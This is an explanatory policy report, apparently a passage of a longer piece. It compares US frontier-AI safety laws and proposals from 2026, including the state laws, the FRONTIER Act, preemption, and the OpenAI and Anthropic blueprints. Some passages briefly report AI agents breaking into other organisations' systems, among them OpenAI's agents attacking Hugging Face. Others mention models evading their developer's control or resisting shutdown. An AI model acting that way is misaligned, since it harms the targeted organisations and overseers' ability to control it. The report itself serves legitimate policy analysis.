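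The Illinois act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every year. From January 2027, they can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The penalty for operating without one can reach $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. CSIS gives the normal deadline for reporting incidents in Illinois as 15 days, but METR, which cites the relevant section of the act, gives 72 hours.

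### Whether only light laws can pass

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI. Six were state bills (SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, and bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts). The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce its models' risks. They differ more on which models, risks and companies they cover, and the European rules have the widest scope.

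From this comparison, CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirror company practice became law. The history of individual provisions supports this:

- SB 1047's shutdown duty doesn't appear in the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.
- Its duties for operators of computing clusters have gone too. People familiar with the EU negotiations told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.
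- Outside assessment dropped out of both SB 53 and RAISE after opposition from industry, but survived in Illinois.

The conclusion is weaker as a prediction. SB 1047 is the only one of the six state bills that had clearly failed. It passed both houses of the legislature in California, where by Governor Newsom's count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based, and failed only because he vetoed it. So a strict bill can win a majority, at least when legislators may expect a veto. Illinois also complicates the pattern, because its law is the newest of the three and in some respects the strictest. Lawmakers there could start from a text that California had already adopted and add one contested duty to it.

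The agreement among the nine frameworks is also weaker evidence of their quality than it might seem, because they are not independent judgements about what works. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the code and the California report. CSIS calls the measures shared by the nine frameworks a minimum common denominator.

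A law that mirrors company practice doesn't guarantee that the practice is good. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. The index found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. If SB 53 covers the other four, they must describe how they assess such capabilities, but the law doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

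### Whether SB 53's narrowness is a strength

The best defence of SB 53 is that a narrow law can be enforced. An attorney general can easily show that a report is missing or a deadline has passed. Under SB 1047, the state would have had to persuade a judge that a risk was unreasonable, with experts on both sides and no agreed test. Companies also know what SB 53 requires, which makes compliance less costly and gives them less reason to fight the law. Two other states adopted much of SB 53's content within a year, and SB 1047 seems very unlikely to have spread so quickly.

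Critics of disclosure alone can still object that the duties that are easy to enforce don't prevent disasters. A regulator can easily prove that a developer failed to publish a report, but a developer that publishes one on a dangerous model breaks no rule. The public may also assume that a model covered by a "safety" law has passed an official test. In that case, the law Newsom signed would create the false sense of security he warned about.

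Both sides have a point, but the defence depends on developers making promises specific enough to enforce, and SB 53 gives them a reason to stay vague. Before 2026 a developer could publish an ambitious framework and, in most cases, quietly fall short of it. Now each broken promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and in Illinois an auditor will check for them. A developer that promises to "test adequately for biological risks" is much less likely to be penalised than one that promises a trial with 100 volunteers and a limit of 25 points. This incentive grows as the states enforce the frameworks more strictly.

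California's earlier drafts contained a partial remedy. SB 1047 would have required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check them. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", a phrase missing from the final act. Restoring either rule would give the Illinois auditors something definite to check. Developers could still choose their own limits, so the rule would remain a disclosure duty and wouldn't need the settled science that Newsom wanted.

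## The FRONTIER Act and other bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI, but its members had drafted bills that start at very different points. One contains only disclosure duties. The FRONTIER Act combines disclosure, compliance audits and adequacy assessments in one statute. Several others would begin by prohibiting the most capable systems.

### A bill with only disclosure duties

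Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced H.R. 8094 in March 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to write disclosure rules for foundation models, which would apply 90 days later. The FTC would have to require information on:

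- the sources, size and composition of the training data, and any data the developer collects from users;
- the model's intended purposes and foreseen risks, and how the developer monitors and responds to incidents;
- its performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including its precautions on 12 sensitive subjects that range from medical questions and biological weapons to elections and hiring;
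- the computation that goes into training and running it;
- the developer's efforts to follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a similar federal standard, or a specification of how the model should behave.

Developers would publish much of this on their own websites, and the FTC would collect it on a central site in a format that software can read. Researchers could then compare models more easily than they can from scattered company documents. Developers would also disclose the computation used for training, which California's law leaves out. But the bill doesn't mention overlap between training data and test questions, which no company adequately disclosed in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

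The bill covers more companies than the state frontier laws. A developer has to comply if its model meets any of four tests: high performance at tasks that pose significant risks, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or training with more than 10^26 operations. The FTC could change the numbers. Fully open-source models are exempt, however capable they are. That is hard to justify for severe risks, because users can often remove the safeguards from an open model. The EU doesn't extend its open-source exemption to models with systemic risk.

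Under H.R. 8094, the developer in the pathogen example might not have to disclose its trial, because it designed the trial itself and the bill refers to public or industry-standard benchmarks. It would not have to write a safety framework or set a limit. The FTC would have to update the disclosure rules every year, but nothing in the bill would start work on a safety standard.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

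Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and those in a higher tier must also carry out the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties | When they begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | No delay for model reports; officials have 180 days to set up incident reporting |
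| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report risks from internal use, normally every three months | For the framework, audit and registration, one year after enactment or 90 days after reaching the tier, whichever is later |
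| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which assesses the developer at least every six months | One year after the government licenses the first assessor able to take on the work, or 90 days after reaching the tier, whichever is later |

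The maximum penalty for breaking most of these duties is $1 million per violation, as in California, but the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation. A large developer that went a year without a framework could in theory owe $365 million. State attorneys general who opt in could receive incident reports and sue for penalties too.

The bill also requires developers to report near misses, which California mostly does not. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, any loss of control over a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights is a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Members of the public can also file reports, which might reveal incidents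 that the developer misses.

### A developer that grows through the tiers

Suppose the act has been in force for several years when a company raises money from investors and trains its first frontier model. The table shows the company's totals for the 36 months up to the end of each year.

| End of year | Spending on AI development | Revenue | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.4 billion | None | Frontier |
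| 2 | $1.9 billion | $20 million | Frontier |
| 3 | $5.9 billion | $60 million | Large |
| 4 | $13.5 billion | $360 million | Large |
| 5 | $27 billion | $1.8 billion | Large |
| 6 | $43 billion | $5.8 billion | Very large |

In its first two years, the company has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as the release date and intended uses, but it doesn't need a safety framework. After the third year, it has 90 days to publish one and hire an auditor. If the framework sets a 25-point limit for the company's pathogen trial, the auditor checks whether the company keeps to it. A licensed assessor doesn't examine whether the limit is sensible until after the sixth year.

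By the end of year four, the company had spent enough for the top tier, but that tier also requires $5 billion in revenue. King identifies this gap and notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. The middle tier has the same fault, which is why the company had no framework at the end of year two despite spending $1.9 billion. A company that keeps its best models for its own research earns little from them, so the revenue test works worst for the companies whose models outsiders are least able to see.

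King would put a developer in the top tier if it met either the revenue test or the spending test. That would close the gap, but it would also put a huge retailer in the top tier as soon as it trained one frontier model. Congress could avoid this by keeping only the spending test.

### Regulating the company or the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that frontier rules should apply to companies rather than to individual models. A law could select the companies by their spending on AI research and development. Their case rests partly on the weaknesses of compute thresholds described earlier. They also argue that many risks depend on a company's overall conduct, including how it protects its models from theft and what it does with them before release, and that a rule for each released model can miss this conduct.

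The FRONTIER Act's assessors would examine a company's governance and internal use of models as well as its releases. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praises the bill for sparing start-ups by tying coverage to investment in research.

But the system covers a company only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion and found a way to build equally capable models with half that computation would have no duties. The official in charge could not lower the threshold to fix this. King proposes letting the official lower it, and also covering any model that scores high enough on dangerous-capability benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

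Regulating companies by their spending would also miss some developers, because a small firm can sometimes make a dangerous model cheaply by fine-tuning or distilling a larger one. The two approaches miss different developers, so it would make sense to cover a company that meets either a spending test or a test of what its models can do.

### Who decides what is adequate

Congress would set the general principle, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve methods for applying it, and a private assessor would decide each case. Assessors would need a licence from the Under Secretary. Each applicant would submit a plan proposing its own tests, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate before granting the licence. Developers would choose which licensed assessor to hire.

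King expects competition to reward good assessors because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, but a developer might well want a lenient one. To discourage leniency, the act requires the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This gives assessors a good reason to be strict, but a mistake may come to light only after a disaster. Victims could sue a licensed assessor only over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

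The principle itself could allow a lot of risk, because it makes safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $500 billion and it has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The developer wouldn't need to add a $1 million filter that would halve the chance of disaster, because the definition compares total benefits with total risk. Under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, by contrast, a court could have asked why the developer had left out such a cheap precaution. The federal definition also allows more risk as models become more useful. The act doesn't require assessors to consider cheap precautions, though the Under Secretary could.

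An adequacy assessment resembles a minimum standard in that someone other than the developer judges what is safe enough. But it isn't one, because the developer may release a model that fails, as the pathogen example showed. The developer could apparently answer the assessor's recommendations by writing that it intends to do nothing. The main pressure on it comes from publicity, because it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days, and customers, insurers and judges would be able to read that its safeguards had failed. That makes the assessment a stronger check than a compliance audit.

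The Under Secretary might be able to set a real minimum through the rules for safety frameworks, for example by capping the permitted gain in a pathogen trial. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), frameworks must conform to these rules. The bill itself is less clear, because it penalises developers that violate its transparency section, and that section lists what a framework must contain without mentioning the Under Secretary's rules. A developer could argue that breaking the rules carries no penalty, though Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the bill.

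The bill also authorises no general funding for the new office, only fees to cover the cost of registration. An official with few staff would struggle to judge an assessor's methods, let alone write stricter ones.

### When the government could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

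1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order can then stop the model for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
3. After a written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
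4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, this applies to the risk, so the disaster itself doesn't have to be close. The Secretary could then stop the model in the pathogen example if its 20-point gain created a material chance of a deadly attack. A court might decide that Congress meant something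 more urgent, since otherwise "imminent" would add very little.

On the broad reading, the Secretary could come close to enforcing a minimum standard, one case at a time. But the Secretary wouldn't have to issue an order, even after an assessor reported an imminent risk. An order would also come too late for a model whose weights were already public, because the developer couldn't recall the copies.

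### How the bill would treat state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft's rules for large frontier developers drew on the state laws and covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's centre for testing AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills to avoid sending the whole package through as many as eight committees.

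Most of the opposition concerned preemption. The draft's three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office confirmed the ban would displace a California law requiring summaries of training data. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Bullock later called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in a comment that King quotes.

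| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that would give way | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Laws less protective than the federal act |
| Duration | Three years unless Congress renewed it | No end date | Full text not released by late November |
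| California's law on training-data summaries | Displaced | Probably survives, as it isn't about catastrophic risk | Survives if it is more protective |

The July bill displaces fewer laws, but for longer. Its effect on existing laws is unclear because it forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations". "New" could refer to duties that states create in the future, or to any duty beyond the federal ones. Trahan's summary supports the second meaning because it names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill does not delay preemption, but its framework and audit duties start at least a year after enactment.

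The clause covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but doesn't list limits on how dangerous a model may be. Apparently, a state could forbid the release of any model that raised novices' success by more than 10 points, but couldn't make the developer publish the result or let an auditor verify it. A court might still find that such a limit conflicted with the federal scheme. The part on incidents applies to any AI model, with no compute threshold, so a state couldn't require reports from a developer of smaller models, even though the federal bill wouldn't require them either.

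In November Trahan began to change the clause. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance a new version of the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would require more incident reports and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released a summary on 19 November proposing "floor preemption", which would let states go further than the federal law but not fall short of it.

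A federal floor would suit a legislature that wants to begin with disclosure, because states could add standards while Congress waited for evidence. The states would also keep pressure on Congress to pass a second law. But someone has to decide which laws are more protective, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only about incidents that injure people, which would make its law stricter than the federal one on speed but weaker on coverage.

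Companies would lose much of what they want from a federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, argued for consistent national rules and warned that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. This concern is reasonable for AI products in general but less persuasive for frontier safety, where the three state laws already resemble one another and mostly spare small firms.

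### Bills that start with prohibitions

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would reverse the usual order by stopping developers before officials write the rules. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Casar does not think slowing development is enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

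This order makes sense if the worst outcome is irreversible, because legislators couldn't learn from such a disaster as they did from the poisonous elixir of 1937.

Deciding what to ban is the hard part. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of the planned bill that describes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria from the bill, including the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The ban could cover models already in use if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a model had to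 meet all of them, a developer could argue that its model lacked one. A ban needs disclosure duties to work, because somebody would have to test the models either way, and a government can't enforce a pause in training unless it knows who is training what.

Other members of Congress proposed narrower restrictions. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

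Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill sets a minimum design requirement that companies keep the technical ability to shut down their advanced systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. SB 1047 included a similar duty, which the state laws dropped. An inspector could check this requirement without testing the model for dangerous capabilities, which makes it a good candidate for an early standard. However, it would not reach copies of a model outside the company's control.

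### Bills that start with standards or a broader plan

Several proposals would have NIST work on standards without waiting for years of disclosures. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have it develop standards for the secure use of AI agents, including how organisations identify and monitor them. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process for testing models. Senator Maria Cantwell's October outline also relies on NIST standards. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes that choice because NIST's guidance is usually voluntary and the agency develops it with industry. For supporters of minimum standards, voluntary guidance is a drawback, because Congress would have to make the standards compulsory or give an agency the power to do so.

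Jacobs and Beyer, who had sponsored the disclosure bill in March, joined Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, to propose a broader plan. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) appeared on 19 November, the day Trahan released her revised summary. Two House groups were therefore preparing competing starting points for the next Congress. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer had an outline rather than a bill, so the exact duties were still open to negotiation.

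*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Soon afterwards, WLRN's list of planned bills included a revived safety bill from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

### What the president did without a statute

While Congress debated, the Trump administration tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from receiving some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrode state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. By then Colorado had replaced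 that act with a lighter law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. Neither the executive order nor the FTC's proposal replaced the state rules with a safety duty on developers.

Bullock writes that the administration became more interested in safety after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the administration issued an executive order in early June asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. The arrangement was voluntary, like the British institute's testing.

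The government also showed that it could stop a model without an AI law. In June, an export directive against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. The suspension was far more drastic than any penalty in the state laws. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign users, and they don't give developers a general safety standard.

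The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action on those grounds. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but an administration could still use export controls and cite a different reason, such as foreign access to the model.

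In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and called for "self-policing". The accord was voluntary and relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company can abandon it without breaking the law. But by signing it, the companies accepted outside audits in principle, which makes it harder for them to argue that a compulsory audit is unworkable.

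### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety already had more than two dozen House members. The incoming Democrats include Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills. His federal agenda goes further than SB 53, with independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them.

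The Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own. An override takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would normally need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and AP reports that he resists anything that could hinder the industry.

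The bills also have to be reintroduced, because unfinished legislation lapses when the new Congress meets in January. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package, but by early December attention had largely moved to the next session. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan one. Her decision to rewrite the bill fits that prediction, though it may lose her Republican votes. Democrats also disagreed over who should handle AI, with some incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special House panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

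Disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry meeting in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported them and that this part of the debate could move quickly. Adequacy assessments also have bipartisan sponsors. A ban on superintelligence or a binding limit on risk would need a much larger change in Republican opinion, or a president willing to sign it.

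Preemption will probably decide whether even the modest version passes. Companies have a strong reason to support a federal law that replaces state rules, but much less reason to support one that adds to them. Democrats may lose the Republican votes they need if they insist on letting states set stricter rules. But if they accept a law that prevents this, states could not add stronger audits or reporting duties while Congress delayed its next step.

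## Blueprints from OpenAI, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation

In the summer of 2026, while Congress debated its bills, two developers and an advocacy group published plans for a federal law. All three plans would keep disclosure duties like those in California, New York and Illinois, but they differ on what to add. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would add compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would also give the government a way to block dangerous models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes binding minimum standards.

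| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | ARI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Mainly the developer, in its own safety framework | The developer, though an outside evaluator judges the remaining risk | A federal regulator |
| Who tests | The developer, CAISI and private assessors | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer and federal examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers |
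| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | A government agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| What must exist first | A CAISI with enough staff, money and methods | Qualified evaluators within six months | Government examiners |
| What happens to state laws | They give way on the same risks | They give way narrowly, and only to a strong federal law | They stay, but federal compliance satisfies any equal or weaker state duty |

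### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then turns the common ones into national law. Most of the requirements it lists, including published frameworks, yearly compliance audits and incident reports, come from the state laws. The plan would also require companies to "implement appropriate safeguards". Congress could write that as a general safety duty like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, but OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide which safeguards are appropriate.

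The main addition is the CAISI evaluation, which the most capable models would have to undergo before public release once the centre had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend changes, but its role would not be "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

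In the earlier pathogen example, CAISI might confirm that the model raises novices' success by 20 percentage points and recommend a filter. The developer could publish that finding, explain why it disagrees and release the model without the filter. That is still more than California requires, because the public would see a government judgement of the model.

OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants private firms, certified by CAISI, to assess the leading developers periodically. Progress towards recursive self-improvement would be among their first priorities.

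### What has to exist before OpenAI's plan can work

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's text provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that the duties form a sequence, though they look like a list, and that many depend on methods and institutions that nobody has built.

| Duty | How soon it could start | What is missing |
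|---|---|---|
| Publish frameworks and model reports | Quickly, because companies and states already have templates | A fixed format, and someone to settle disputes over redactions |
| Protect whistleblowers | Quickly, because other laws provide models | A definition of "severe risk" |
| Report incidents | After someone defines a reportable incident | An agreed threshold |
| Undergo compliance audits | After qualified auditors exist | Auditors and common audit standards |
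| Undergo CAISI evaluation | After several years of preparation | Agreed tests, expert staff and secure computers |

Defining an incident may take longer than it seems. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Designing the tests is harder still, because researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with developers and rely partly on the developers' own measurements. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Companies could therefore shape the standard even if a government agency wrote it.

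She also questions the need for private auditors. Governments usually license outside assessors when they have too many products to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Federal staff might start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors might make sense if the number of assessments grows.

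She is partly unfair to call the prerequisites unstated. OpenAI wants CAISI to have staff, funding and legal authority before its evaluations become compulsory, and says new responsibilities should arrive "incrementally". But OpenAI sets no such condition for the yearly audits and is vague about the timing of preemption.

Khan's criticism of the missed-deadline rule is stronger. An overloaded CAISI would miss more deadlines, so the evaluation would restrain developers least when many powerful models arrived at once. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She recognises that OpenAI's design avoids giving one government body control over every release, a legitimate aim, but publicity and later lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe.

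### The gap after early preemption

OpenAI proposes displacing state laws on frontier safety "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". This could mean when Congress enacts the framework or when the framework is working, which might be years later.

Suppose, with invented dates, that Congress passes such a law in March 2027 and the state laws lapse that day. Federal officials finish the reporting rules in early 2028, the first auditors qualify in 2029, and CAISI begins mandatory evaluations in 2030. For most of a year, developers would have no legal duty to publish a framework or report an incident. The audits that Illinois had scheduled for 2028 would never start, and no law would require an outside check until 2029.

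Congress could prevent much of this by copying the state duties and starting the federal versions on the day the state ones lapse. Khan points out that SB 53 already has definitions and penalties that Congress could adopt. States would still be unable to add evaluations of their own while CAISI prepared. To solve that problem, Congress could displace each kind of state rule only after an official certifies that the federal replacement is operating. Companies would have to follow several sets of rules for longer, and a slow official could prolong the overlap, but neither problem seems as serious as a period with no rules. Khan adds that preemption is among the hardest choices to reverse.

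Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar objection in June 2025, when Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He wrote that without a clear federal plan, the ban would bring "the worst of both worlds", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

### Why Anthropic moved beyond transparency

At that time Amodei wanted a national transparency standard. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have required large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks and to summarise their tests when releasing a model. The attorney general could have sought penalties for material violations, but developers would have had 30 days to correct them. The government would have had no power to stop a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports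 that in September 2025 the company backed SB 53 as a possible starting point for national rules, saying that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why he had begun with transparency. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous, but he didn't know which dangers would come first or how to test for them. A detailed law could have imposed pointless work and missed the main risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen under its own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements for future models, a company could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turned out to matter little. A statute is also harder to change than a company's policy. The plan was to require disclosure first and use the evidence to write a targeted law later.

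By June 2026 he thought the time for that law had come. His main example was Anthropic's Mythos model, which he thought had proved that the cybersecurity risks were real, and he expected that biological risks might follow soon. He now compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards.

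Supporters of disclosure first hope for changes of position like Amodei's once the risks become clear. But his essay gives little evidence that disclosure laws reveal those risks, because he was persuaded mainly by what his own company's model could do. SB 53 had been in force for only five months, and the state wasn't due to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027.

### The blocking power in Anthropic's framework

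Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses for its upper tier. To be covered, a developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A company that spent heavily on research but earned little would therefore still have duties, which would close the gap that King found in the FRONTIER Act.

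The framework focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three dangers worse. A developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and, within six months of the law's enactment, engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the developer's best models and the unredacted risk report, and would publish a judgement on whether the report's conclusions were right, which amounts to an adequacy assessment. Anthropic admits that no mature evaluation industry exists yet, so Khan's doubts about OpenAI's auditors apply here too. A government agency could eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

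Anthropic sets out options for the blocking power and leaves the choice to policymakers. In one version, an agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

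The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing more covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. The second restriction would protect developers from political decisions, but it would make the government depend on the evaluator's findings. If a lenient evaluator cleared the pathogen model, the agency could not intervene just because its own scientists disagreed. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers.

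### The narrower power in the draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. The company told Reuters that the draft represented its June proposals, but published accounts of the draft describe a narrower power to stop a model than most of the June options did.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, a poor evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage |
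| Source of the danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control |
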